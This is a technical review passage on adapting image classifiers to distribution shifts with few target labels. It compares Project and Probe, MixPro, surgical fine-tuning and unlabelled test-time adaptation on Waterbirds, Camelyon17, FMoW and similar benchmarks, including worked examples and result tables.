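In the second step, they compute the $d$ scores $\Pi_i^\top f(x)$ for each labelled target example and fit a linear classifier to them. With two classes and $d = 1$, this classifier has only two parameters, a weight and an intercept, compared with 1,025 for a probe on the full embedding.

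The two-feature version of Waterbirds from the last section shows what the perpendicularity does. A probe on source data learned the score $2.20\,c + 2.94\,s$, whose sign always follows the background entry $s$, even when the bird entry $c$ disagrees. This is the first direction. Anything perpendicular to it is a multiple of $2.94\,c - 2.20\,s$, whose sign always follows the bird. The constraint has thus forced the second direction to use the neglected feature. A classifier that receives both scores can remove the background completely, since

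$$2.20\,(2.20\,c + 2.94\,s) + 2.94\,(2.94\,c - 2.20\,s) \approx 13.5\,c.$$

Chen and colleagues found something similar in real embeddings. They trained one reference classifier on Waterbirds images with the usual backgrounds, to represent "background", and another on images with unusual backgrounds, to represent "bird". The first few directions learned from the source data were closer to the background classifier than to the bird classifier, but a small set of directions captured both. A random set had to be much larger to do the same. Without the constraint that directions be perpendicular, the method often learned only the shortcut and failed under severe shifts, though it could still handle mild ones.

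The method is very cheap. Chen and colleagues carried out nearly 30,000 runs within 24 hours on four ordinary processors and no GPU.

### Bias, variance and the number of labels

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the fitted classifier $\hat w_d$ is than the best linear classifier on the target, $w_T^*$. Let $P_d$ be the projection onto the $d$ kept directions, and suppose the loss never exceeds $B$. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

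$$\mathcal{L}_T(\hat w_d) - \mathcal{L}_T(w_T^*) \;\lesssim\; \big\|(I - P_d)\,w_T^*\big\|_2 \;+\; \frac{\sqrt{d} + B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

The first term is the *bias*, the part of the best target classifier that lies in the discarded directions. More labels do not reduce it. The second term is the *variance*, the error from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. It depends on $d$ and on the total number of target labels $M$ (not the number per class), but not on the shift.

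The symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants, so the values below are useful only for comparing one $d$ with another.

| Directions $d$ | $\sqrt{d/M}$ with $M = 32$ | Labels needed to bring it down to 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 32 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 512 |
| 1,024 | 5.7 | 32,768 |

The bound for the full embedding is useless at $M = 32$ because a typical loss is already below 1 when the classifier guesses, but this doesn't prove that the probe fails.

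The preprint's proof also has a loose step. It assumes that every entry of the original embedding is bounded and concludes that the projected embedding has a length of order $\sqrt{d}$. But an embedding of 1,024 ones has length 32, and it keeps that length when projected onto the single direction it points in, where $d = 1$. The proof needs a slightly different assumption to get $\sqrt{d}$, that each of the $d$ projected scores is bounded.

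The choice of directions determines how fast the bias falls. If source and target are the same, the first direction is the best target classifier, so the bias is zero at $d = 1$. With random directions, the bias shrinks only like $\sqrt{1 - d/D}$, so keeping 256 of 1,024 directions leaves out a component 87% as long as $w_T^*$.

Severe shifts require more directions because they rotate the best target classifier away from the first source direction. Chen and colleagues study this in a Gaussian model where the class centres stay fixed and the noise around them changes. Suppose the centres are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. In the source, the noise has variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, so the best classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 10)$. In the target, the variances are swapped, so the best weights are proportional to $(10, 1)$, nearly perpendicular to the source weights.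 Using only the source direction gives at most 86% accuracy on the target, while using both directions allows 99.95%.

Each extra direction has to be paid for in labels. To keep $\sqrt{d/M}$ constant, a developer who doubles $d$ must also double $M$.

In simulations with 20-dimensional Gaussian data, Chen and colleagues found that one direction was best at every sample size when there was no shift, while all 20 were needed under the most severe shift. The pattern was the same for real images from Waterbirds and CelebA. A single direction did best when the target consisted of images that follow the spurious correlation, but more directions and more labels were needed when it consisted only of the minority groups.

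However, a high score on the minority target doesn't show that adaptation has made the model use the bird's features. The target contains only landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so the background still predicts the label perfectly, but in reverse. A classifier can do well by reversing the sign of the background's weight.

### Accuracy with 1 to 128 labels per class

Chen and colleagues used embeddings from a CLIP image network without fine-tuning it. They compared Project and Probe with a random projection, an ordinary linear probe, and a method by Teney and colleagues that trains many source classifiers and penalizes similarity between them.

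Chen and colleagues tested Project and Probe on several target distributions from each of four datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA, the Camelyon tumour slides and a set of collages), with 2, 8, 32 or 128 labels per class. Averaged over the targets, it was best or tied for best on every dataset at every label count. Its lead over the ordinary linear probe was largest when labels were scarce. Teney and colleagues' method did about as well under mild shifts, but under severe ones it did not reach high accuracy even with many target labels. Chen and colleagues report that Project and Probe improved on earlier methods, such as the linear probe, by 5 to 15% overall.

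The other two datasets have more classes. Living17 has 17 kinds of animal, and its target contains different varieties of each kind than its source does. FMoW has satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, and its target images are from Africa. The table shows accuracy, with standard errors over ten runs in brackets.

| Dataset and method | 1 label per class | 2 per class | 5 per class |
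|---|---|---|---|
| Living17, random projection | 85.7 (0.6) | 92.7 (1.0) | 99.2 (0.1) |
| Living17, ordinary probe | 87.1 (0.9) | 95.0 (0.9) | 98.8 (0.3) |
| Living17, Project and Probe | 91.2 (0.4) | 95.7 (0.7) | 99.2 (0.06) |
| FMoW, random projection | 16.3 (0.7) | 23.6 (0.6) | 33.3 (0.6) |
| FMoW, ordinary probe | 17.5 (0.8) | 24.0 (0.6) | 35.1 (0.6) |
| FMoW, Project and Probe | 20.2 (0.9) | 28.7 (1.1) | 37.2 (0.8) |

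On Living17, the advantage is clear only with one label per class. With five, random directions do just as well. On FMoW, the advantage is 2.7, 4.7 and 2.1 points. Interpolating between the probe's scores suggests that the probe would need about 3.3 labels per class to match the 28.7% that Project and Probe reaches with two, so the source data replace roughly 80 of about 200 labels.

These gains partly depend on more target labels than the table shows. The number of directions, $d$, matters a great deal, and the best choice depends on how severe the shift is, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Chen and colleagues chose among six values of $d$ from 1 to 1,024 using a target validation set, which they also used to choose the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. They also used held-out target accuracy to decide when to stop training. Keeping all 1,024 directions only rotates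 and rescales the embedding, so one of the six options is close to the ordinary probe. With a good validation set, the method is therefore unlikely to do much worse than the probe.

In the published version, Chen and colleagues add two limitations: complicated targets generally need more directions and therefore more data, and the benefit shrinks as target labels become plentiful.

### Collages whose targets contradict each other

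The collage test is the only case here where source-only training must fail. Each input belongs to one of two classes and combines four small images, one each from CIFAR (photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and SVHN (house numbers). In the source data, all four images indicate the same class. In each of the four target distributions, only the image from one of these datasets still indicates the class.

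If a collage has a digit from class 0 and a photograph from class 1, the correct label is 0 in the digit target and 1 in the photograph target. The source data contain no such collages, so a model cannot learn from that data which tile to follow.

It is possible to work out how well a single classifier could do on all four targets, if the three irrelevant tiles are random. Even if the classifier recognises every tile perfectly, the best it can do is go with the majority. One collage in eight has four tiles that agree, half have three against one, and three in eight are split evenly. Averaged over the four targets, the majority answer is right with probability

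$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.6875.$$

No classifier can therefore exceed 68.75% on all four, however robustly someone has fine-tuned it.

Very few labels are enough to tell the targets apart. An irrelevant tile agrees with a given label half the time, so it agrees with all $M$ labels with probability $2^{-M}$. With two labels per class, the relevant tile is the only one that matches all four labels in 82% of cases, and with eight per class it almost always is. Adaptation is harder in practice because the method has to find the tiles within the embedding. Chen and colleagues needed more directions and more labels for the clothes and photograph targets.

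The collages therefore support Chen and colleagues' premise that no single predictor does well on all the targets. Waterbirds and Camelyon do not support it, because a classifier that looks only at the bird does well on every Waterbirds target, and what counts as a tumour in Camelyon does not change between hospitals.

### How MixPro mixes source and target

Project and Probe chooses its directions before it has seen any target example. Xue and colleagues argue that it may therefore throw away something the target needs. Their method uses the target examples from the start. For every source example $x_i^s$, MixPro picks a random target example $x_{j_i}^t$ of the same class and takes a weighted average of the two embeddings:

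$$\tilde z_i = (1-s)\,f(x_i^s) + s\,f(x_{j_i}^t).$$

Each mixture keeps the label that its source and target images share. An ordinary linear classifier then trains on all the mixtures. On Waterbirds, two target images per class give four target images and 4,795 mixtures. Each of the two target landbirds appears in about 1,840 mixtures, each time with a different source landbird.

Setting $s = 0$ gives a source classifier, and $s = 1$ gives an ordinary probe on copies of the few target examples. In between, the classifier gets information from both. Within a class, the mixtures have mean and covariance

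$$(1-s)\,\mu_S + s\,\hat\mu_T \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-s)^2\,\Sigma_S + s^2\,\hat\Sigma_T,$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\Sigma_S$ describe the source embeddings of that class and the hats mark estimates from the target examples. Two target examples differ from each other in only one direction, so $\hat\Sigma_T$ is zero in all the others. A probe on the target alone treats features as reliable just because they did not vary between two pictures. The source term corrects this by supplying the variation seen in thousands of examples.

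MixPro resembles *mixup*, an older technique that averages random pairs of training examples. But mixup also averages the labels of different classes and draws a new weight for each pair. Xue and colleagues fix $s$ for the whole dataset because $s$ sets the balance between source and target.

Mixing requires source and target embeddings at the same time, which is a problem if a hospital can't share its data. Xue and colleagues also tested a version that stores only the average source embedding of each class. This version did slightly worse than full MixPro but beat all the other methods.

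### A feature that looks useless in the source

Xue and colleagues illustrate their criticism of Project and Probe with three perpendicular directions, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. In the source, half the examples carry the label $y = \pm1$ along $v_1$ and half along $v_2$, while $v_3$ contains only noise. In the target, half the examples carry the label along $v_2$ and half along $v_3$, while $v_1$ contains only noise.

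With squared error and unlimited source data, Project and Probe's first direction is $v_1 + v_2$. Any later direction must be perpendicular to it and is therefore uncorrelated with the source label, so according to the proof the best choice is a vector of length zero, and the projection keeps nothing along $v_3$. The classifier is right on the half of the target that uses $v_2$ and can only guess on the other half, so its accuracy is about 75% however many target labels there are.

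MixPro learns the weights $(1, 1, 1)$. Each mixture contains the label twice, once with weight $1-s$ from the source and once with weight $s$ from the target, so these weights return

$$(1-s)\,y + s\,y = y,$$

apart from noise. On a target example they return $y$ plus the noise along $v_1$, which is correct nearly every time if the noise is small.

The example is less damaging than it looks. Chen and colleagues describe their directions as an orthonormal basis, and in such a basis every direction has length one and cannot shrink to nothing. Among the unit-length directions perpendicular to $v_1 + v_2$, the one with the lowest squared error is the one along which the source data vary least. When the noise is small, that is $v_3$. Project and Probe with $d = 2$ would then keep exactly the feature that the theorem has it discard. (The code in the preprint does let the lengths vary, so the truth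 may lie in between.)

The concern remains because source labels provide no basis for ranking $v_3$ ahead of any other direction that is useless in the source. This example had only one such direction, but a real embedding may have hundreds, and a small $d$ would probably exclude the right one.

### Choosing the mixing weight

A larger $s$ brings the classifier closer to the target but also makes it more sensitive to random variation in the few target examples. When the noise is very large, Xue and colleagues find that the part of the error due to the small sample scales as $s^2/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of target labels. Lowering $s$ from 1 to 0.5 therefore reduces that part to a quarter, the same reduction as using sixteen times as many labels. The rest of the error also depends on $s$, so a lower $s$ is not always better.

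They analyse the trade-off more closely in a model of a spurious correlation. One coordinate of the embedding holds the core feature, equal to the label plus noise of variance $\sigma_1^2$. Another holds a spurious feature that matches the label with probability $p$ in the source and one half in the target. The remaining coordinates contain pure noise, and $r$ is the total variance of that noise divided by the number of target labels. The result is an exact formula for the squared error on the target. With $p = 0.95$, $\sigma_1^2 = 0.25$ and a penalty of 0.1 on large weights, it gives these values:

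| Mixing weight $s$ | Error with $r = 1$ | Error with $r = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (source only) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 1 (target only) | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Going from $r = 1$ to $r = 4$ amounts to having a quarter of the target labels. The best weight $s$ in the table drops from 0.7 to 0.3, and training on the target alone goes from much better than the source classifier to worse than it. A stronger spurious correlation raises the best $s$. Xue and colleagues confirmed on three real datasets that the best weight falls with fewer target labels.

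So $s$ has no safe default like the 0.5 that Wortsman and colleagues recommend for averaging weights in WiSE-FT, and it has to be chosen for each target.

### Results on eight datasets

Three of the eight datasets have spurious correlations: Waterbirds, bFFHQ and UrbanCars. The bFFHQ task is to tell young faces from old ones, and most of the young faces are women. In UrbanCars, the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car, and both fail to match in only one source image in 400. The other five datasets have targets from a new domain: a new hospital (Camelyon), a new camera location (Terra Incognita), sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons (PACS), photographs of household objects after training on art, clip art and product pictures (Office-Home), and photographs from another collection (VLCS).

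Xue and colleagues tested 2, 4, 8 and 16 labels per class, except on Terra Incognita, where the rarest animal at the new location has only 12 pictures. They used a large image network, which they left unchanged, and a ResNet-50, which they first fine-tuned on the source data in the ordinary way. Without that fine-tuning, the ResNet-50's accuracy would have been significantly lower.

MixPro beat the baselines by 4.3 points on average with two labels per class and by 3.9 points with four. The largest gain was 7 points. The labeling effort varies widely between datasets, since two labels per class means 4 labels on Waterbirds and 130 on Office-Home, which has 65 classes.

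Project and Probe did much worse in these tests than in Chen and colleagues' own. It was fairly good when all groups were equally common in the target, but worse than other methods when the target held only minority groups, and disappointing overall on the five new domains. Teney and colleagues' method generally beat it, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found. This could be because the two papers used different embeddings, or because Xue and colleagues had to decide how to combine Teney and colleagues' classifiers on the target. The reversal suggests that the ranking of these methods depends on details that a developer would have trouble checking with four labels.

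Xue and colleagues also compared MixPro, which leaves the network unchanged, with two methods that change it. One adjusts the normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside the network. On the PACS sketches, MixPro scored 75.4% against 72.5% with one label per class, 77.1% against 76.7% with five, and 79.5% against 79.4% with ten. Its advantage was therefore nearly gone at five labels per class, or 35 in total. The other method mixes images as well as embeddings and trains the whole network. MixPro had higher average precision than this method on both PACS (84.5 against 82.0) and Office-Home (90.8 against 85.1).

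### Choosing settings with only the few labels

For these main results, Xue and colleagues chose $s$ and the other settings with a large target validation set, as earlier studies had done. They then repeated the comparison without that validation set on five datasets (Terra Incognita, VLCS, UrbanCars, bFFHQ and Office-Home).

They chose the setting by *2-fold cross-validation* on the labels they already had, so they needed no extra labels. This method splits the target examples into two halves, trains on one half and tests on the other, then swaps them. The final classifier trains on all the examples with the setting that had the best total score.

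In the smallest case there are two classes with two labels each, so each half holds one example per class. MixPro has 45 combinations of learning rate, penalty and mixing weight $s$, and each gets a score from 0 to 4, so many must tie. The trial classifiers also train on half as many target examples as the final one. Since the best $s$ is lower with fewer examples, cross-validation probably favours a weight that is somewhat too low.

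Cross-validation worked better than one might expect. Accuracy fell, mostly by less than 10%, and MixPro still outperformed the other methods. But a drop of several points would be as large as MixPro's average lead over the baselines, so with this few labels, how a developer chooses the settings can matter as much as which method they choose. Cross-validation should be more reliable on Office-Home, where even the smallest test has 130 labels.

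### Missing comparisons with robust fine-tuning

Neither paper's main experiments include a robustly fine-tuned model as a baseline. All the baselines are other methods that use the same few target labels. The results therefore show which method works best with a few labels on a given embedding, but not whether adapting with those labels works better than robust fine-tuning without any target labels.

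Results on FMoW can be roughly compared across papers. In the worst region, Wortsman and colleagues' CLIP reached 46.0% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 49.5% with WiSE-FT. Africa is one of the regions, so accuracy there was at least this high. Project and Probe reached 37.2% in Africa with five labels per class, or 310 target labels. The WiSE-FT model was therefore at least 12 points more accurate there without using any target labels.

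A likely reason for the gap is that Project and Probe uses the source labels only to choose directions in a frozen embedding, and CLIP's embedding is not very good for satellite images. The papers also used different versions of CLIP, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller ViT-B/16 in the ordinary way and still got 39.2% in the worst region, again with no target labels.

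Untuned CLIP scored 23.8% in its worst region, which is more than Project and Probe scored in Africa with one label per class (20.2%) but less than with two labels (28.7%).

A developer with plenty of source labels for a task like FMoW should therefore fine-tune the network before trying a few-shot head. The two approaches can be combined, since Project and Probe, like MixPro, accepts embeddings from any network. Chen and colleagues mention fine-tuning on source data as a possible addition, and Xue and colleagues used a ResNet-50 already fine-tuned this way. But neither paper's main experiments put a few-shot head on a network fine-tuned for robustness, and how much a few target labels would add to WiSE-FT's 49.5% is unknown.

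## Which layers to retrain for a new hospital, a new region or a corrupted image

Project and Probe and MixPro learn only a new head, which is not enough when the shift degrades the embedding itself, as heavy noise in a photograph can. Developers then have to change some of the network's own weights. The survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes the usual practice of updating the later layers and freezing the early ones, which hold more general features. Lee and colleagues found that updating the early layers and freezing the later ones works better for some shifts.

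### Tuning one block and freezing the rest

Lee and colleagues call their procedure *surgical fine-tuning*. Developers first train a network on source data. They then choose a set $S$ of neighbouring layers and train only those on the labelled target examples:

$$\min_{\theta_i,\; i \in S}\; \hat{\mathcal{L}}_T(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n),$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of layer $i$ and $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_T$ for the loss on the target labels. All other layers keep their source values. If $S$ contains only the last layer, this is last-layer retraining, and if it contains every layer, it is full fine-tuning.

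"Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts" divides two ResNets into three or four blocks plus a last layer, and tunes each part separately under seven shifts. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C add severe noise, blur or snow to familiar photographs. Living-17 and Entity-30 keep the classes but change the subtypes within them, so that "bear" means black and sloth bears in the source and brown and polar bears in the target. CIFAR-Flip replaces each label $y$, numbered 0 to 9, with $9-y$.

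| Target | Target labels for training | No adaptation | All layers | Best single block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 1,000 | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | first |
| ImageNet-C | 5,000 | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | first |
| Living-17 | 850 | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | middle |
| Entity-30 | 1,500 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | not stated | 0.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | last layer |
| Waterbirds | 400 | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | last layer |
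| CelebA | 400 | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | last layer |

(The Waterbirds and CelebA figures are probably worst-group accuracies. A network that is nearly always right on the two majority groups could not score much below 50% on average over four equal groups.)

The best block to retrain depends on which stage of processing the shift disturbs. Retraining the early layers works best for corrupted pixels, the middle layers for new subgroups of a class, and the last layer for a changed link between features and labels. CIFAR-Flip is an extreme case of a changed link. Its labels are reversed, so reversing the order of the ten sets of weights in the head corrects the shift exactly, and changing the features is unnecessary.

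Retraining only some layers is often only slightly better than full fine-tuning, and on Living-17 and Waterbirds the difference is within the variation between runs. But when Lee and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with CLIP, tuning a middle block gave 86.1% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for all layers and 72.6% for the last layer.

On CIFAR-10-C, tuning the early layers helped with as few as one labelled image per class, or ten in total. Its lead over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of labels grew, but was still almost three points with 1,000 labels.

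Gradual unfreezing from the last layer backwards, the usual practice, scored lower than full fine-tuning on all seven targets. Unfreezing from the first layer forwards did better on CIFAR-10-C (80.5% against 78.8%) but much worse on CelebA (71.9% against 78.5%), which fits the pattern in the table.

Lee and colleagues also damaged a network by adding noise to the weights of one block, then tried to repair it. When the damage was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining the whole network and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. The choice of what to retrain mattered less when the last layer was damaged, since retraining the block before it worked just as well as retraining the layer itself (92.0% against 91.8%). Retraining the whole network came within a percentage point of the best repair except when the damage was in the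 first block.

### How full fine-tuning forgets

A small linear network shows why retraining every layer can do harm when there are few labels. Suppose the correct answer is always $y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and the network computes $v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3)$. In the source data $x_3$ is always zero, so training on it gives $v = b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and leaves $b_3$ at its starting value, say 0. In the target data $x_3$ is sometimes nonzero. There are two labelled target examples, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, both with answer 1.

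If only the first layer changes, $v$ stays at 1, $b_3$ rises to 1, and the network is correct on every input. If $v$ changes too, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $v^2 - b_1^2 - b_3^2$ at its starting value of 0, and training stops at $v \approx 1.19$ and $b_1 = b_3 \approx 0.84$. The network now fits both labelled examples, but $b_2$ is still 1 because neither example involves $x_2$. The network therefore outputs 1.19 for $(0,1,0)$, where its output was correct before training.

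Lee and colleagues prove a general version for a target that is half source inputs and half inputs in $d_{\text{new}}$ new directions. With more than $10\,d_{\text{new}}\ln(2/\delta)$ labels, first-layer tuning learns the target perfectly with probability at least $1-\delta$. In a network with a single feature, full fine-tuning always leaves some error when there are fewer labels than directions in which the source inputs vary. With one new direction and $\delta = 0.05$, 37 labels satisfy both conditions if the source varies in at least 38 directions. The theorem does not give the size of this error. It also stops applying once labels outnumber the source directions, which fits the shrinking gap on CIFAR-10-C.

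Sometimes a solution exists only if the right layer is retrained. Lee and colleagues consider networks whose first layer ends in a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero. If a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix $A$, replacing the first layer's weights $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ undoes it. Retraining only the last layer may fail, because a corruption that reverses the sign of the inputs can turn every feature into zero. If the labels change sign instead, reversing the sign of the last layer's weights solves the problem. Retraining only the first layer can't solve it if the last layer's weights are all positive, because the ReLU's outputs are never negative and the network therefore can't produce a negative answer.

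### Hospital slides and satellite images

Lee and colleagues also tested two natural shifts, using the Camelyon17 tumour slides and the FMoW satellite images from WILDS. Camelyon17 has about 450,000 source patches and about 84,000 target patches from another hospital. FMoW has 520,000 source images and about 2,500 target images of Africa.

They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on each source with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which uses one learning rate for the whole network. They then tuned different parts of it on 100 target patches for Camelyon17 (50 per class) or 62 target images for FMoW (one per class). The *patch-embedding layer* in the table is the network's first layer, which turns each small square of the image into a vector. The last three columns show results for the same experiment with another optimiser, *AdamW*, which makes smaller updates to weights whose gradients are consistently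 large. Standard deviations over three runs are in brackets.

| Part tuned on target labels | Camelyon17, SGD | FMoW, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW, larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 | 96.2 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| All layers | 92.3 (1.7) | 38.9 (0.5) | 96.4 (0.4) | 29.2 (2.6) | 52.9 (1.2) |
| Patch-embedding layer | 95.6 (0.4) | 36.0 (0.1) | 96.9 (0.1) | 41.8 (0.1) | 50.1 (1.6) |
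| First 3 blocks | 92.5 (0.5) | 39.8 (1.0) | 95.0 (0.2) | 26.7 (1.3) | 51.6 (0.9) |
| Last 3 blocks | 87.5 (4.1) | 44.9 (2.6) | 96.6 (0.1) | 46.1 (2.3) | 52.4 (0.6) |
| Last layer | 90.1 (1.5) | 36.9 (5.5) | 96.7 (0.1) | 42.6 (0.1) | 52.3 (0.3) |

With SGD, the results fit the pattern. A different stain or scanner mostly changes colours and textures, and retraining the first layer on 100 patches removes about two thirds of the errors. Buildings in Africa differ in shape and spacing, and retraining the later blocks helps most there. The 44.9% on FMoW is also well above what Project and Probe reached with five labels per class on a frozen CLIP network.

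The AdamW columns weaken the case for using target labels on Camelyon17, because the network starts at 96.2% without any and the best repair adds 0.7 points. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains the high starting accuracy. It compared optimisers on five datasets with distribution shift, choosing all settings by source accuracy. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital was 86.8% with SGD, 94.3% with SGD and a frozen patch-embedding layer, and 95.7% with AdamW.

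That layer holds under 1% of the network's weights, but at the start of fine-tuning its gradients are far larger than those of other layers, so SGD changes it too much. A control experiment with ResNets traced the large gradients to pretraining with AdamW. Training on the 100 target patches in Lee and colleagues' SGD experiment was therefore probably in part repairing damage from source training, rather than adapting the network to the new hospital.

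A developer with only source data would have had trouble noticing the damage, because all three ways of training scored 99.4% or 99.5% on the source hospitals. AdamW is not always the safe choice either. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues got 92.6% at the new hospital with SGD and 87.9% with AdamW.

On FMoW, target labels still help after the switch to AdamW. Tuning the last three blocks of the smaller CLIP raised accuracy from 41.7% to 46.1%, whereas tuning all layers lowered it to 29.2%. With the larger model, ViT-L/14, the choice of layers made little difference, and full fine-tuning did slightly better. ViT-L/14 scored 50.3% in Africa with no target labels, more than the smaller model did with 62 labels, one per class, so using a larger pretrained model helped more here than adding those labels.

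Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that even networks pretrained on tissue slides are still sensitive to a hospital's scanners and stains. Their fine-tuning recipe raised the average score of ten such networks on a robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. They work at Waiv, a company that has released two of the improved models.

The hospital's choice of patches to label probably matters as well. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) argues that the results of retraining only the normalisation layers depend on how well the target training samples represent the whole target distribution. A hundred patches from one slide may not represent the rest of a hospital's slides well.

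### Labels spent on choosing the layer

The counts above leave out the held-out target labels that Lee and colleagues used in every labelled experiment to choose the learning rate and when to stop training. For Camelyon17, these were another 100 labelled patches, bringing the total to 200. They do not say how many they used for FMoW, where the training set has only 62 images.

Choosing the layer takes more selection still. Lee and colleagues' reference method tunes every block, then keeps the one with the best accuracy on held-out target labels. With eight learning rates and the five choices of layers in the table, a developer would compare 40 models. An accuracy near 95% measured on 100 patches has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the whole gap between the patch-embedding layer and full fine-tuning was 3.3 points. (The models would share the same test patches, which makes the comparison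 somewhat more reliable than this suggests.)

Knowing the kind of shift could replace some of this search. A hospital that has changed its scanner has good reason to try retraining the first layer. The shift in FMoW is harder to classify in advance, because its images differ in both place and time, and Lee and colleagues classed it as a shift in features partly by reasoning about what is visible from above.

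They also tried to pick layers automatically. Their better rule, *Auto-RGN*, computes for each group of weights the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert_2}{\lVert \theta \rVert_2}$$

of the size of the gradient to the size of the weights, and gives groups with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. It needs one training run instead of one per block. Averaged over the seven targets in the first table, full fine-tuning scored 79.8%, Auto-RGN 80.7% and the best single block 82.7%, so the rule captured less than a third of the possible gain. On CelebA it did no better than full fine-tuning. A second rule, which froze layers with noisy gradients, failed completely on CIFAR-Flip, with 17.3%.

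Gradients seem to help identify which layers to retrain, but not reliably enough to find the best ones. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) tested all 35 ways of retraining three of an image network's seven groups of layers to correct its mistakes. The 15 choices that included the group with the largest gradients fixed an average of 6.2 more errors than they caused, while the other 20 caused an average of 1.4 more than they fixed. The group with the largest gradients was a good choice but not the best one. The experiment involved no new distribution, but it is a reason to compare any rule for choosing layers with all the alternatives.

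### Adapting without target labels

A hospital with no labelled slides could still adapt to its unlabelled ones. Lee and colleagues tested this with *MEMO*, a method that takes one test image, makes 32 altered copies and averages the predicted class probabilities into $\bar p$. It then changes the weights to reduce the entropy

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p_y \ln \bar p_y ,$$

which is low when the network gives the same confident answer for all copies. In the *episodic* version, the network returns to its original weights after each image. In the *online* version the changes accumulate.

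| Layers that adapt | CIFAR-10-C, episodic | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, episodic | ImageNet-C, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| All | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| First block | – | – | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

When all layers adapted online on ImageNet-C, accuracy collapsed to 1.8%. The network can minimise entropy by giving every picture the same class with full confidence, and nothing in the loss penalises that. *CAMA* (2026) analyses such collapses in models like CLIP. Corruption squeezes the image embeddings closer together, which biases predictions towards some classes, and minimising entropy then amplifies the bias. When only the first block adapted, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, presumably because the network was less able to reach this useless solution.

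Some of these runs also used target labels. For CIFAR-10-C, Lee and colleagues chose MEMO's settings using 1,000 labelled corrupted images, the same number they used to train the supervised version. For ImageNet-C, they took the settings from the original MEMO paper. They also tried TENT, another entropy method, which changes only normalisation layers, but freezing parts of it did not give the expected results and they dropped it.

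Later work on adaptation without labels also suggests that updating all parameters is unnecessary. *POEM* (2025) found that adapting the normalisation weights in only the shallow layers worked about as well as adapting them in all layers. *ZOTTA* (2026) updates three layers of a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, chosen by comparing how cleanly each layer's features cluster in 64 source images and 64 target images. This worked better than updating all parameters or choosing layers by gradient size.

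Unlabelled data have been less useful on natural shifts. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), most methods did not beat ordinary training on source data, even with careful tuning, although nearly all worked on a standard test that moves from photographs to sketches. Camelyon17 and FMoW were partial exceptions. Noisy Student, which trains a network on its own predicted labels, consistently helped on both, as did SwAV, which pretrains on the unlabelled images.

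Much of the gain on Camelyon17 needed no target data. Randomly varying the colours of the source patches to imitate different stains raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. One labelled slide from the new hospital gave about the same gain in the earlier WILDS experiment.

### Robots and other tests from 2026

The link between the kind of shift and the part to retrain also appears in robot-control models with up to 7 billion parameters. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, retrained each part of five such models separately on 20 demonstrations per task and measured how far its weights moved relative to their size. Changes in lighting and colour mostly moved the vision network, while rephrased instructions mostly moved the language network. New objects moved both the vision network and the part that outputs movements. For each kind of shift, the same part moved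 most in all five models, and the results matched on a second benchmark in all 25 combinations of model and shift. Weight movement is an indirect measure of which part needs retraining, because a large component can also change to compensate for errors that arise elsewhere in the network.

When several things changed at once, tuning a single part of the model did worse than spreading the tuning across it. Syed and colleagues compared methods that train the same number of added weights using *LoRA*, which freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small correction to each. When appearance, layout, objects and instructions all changed, OpenVLA-OFT had a 62.4% success rate with LoRA spread evenly and 56.1% with it concentrated on the single most affected part. Spreading it evenly also did better in the other four models. A new hospital may combine shifts in this way, with different scanners,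 patients and disease rates.

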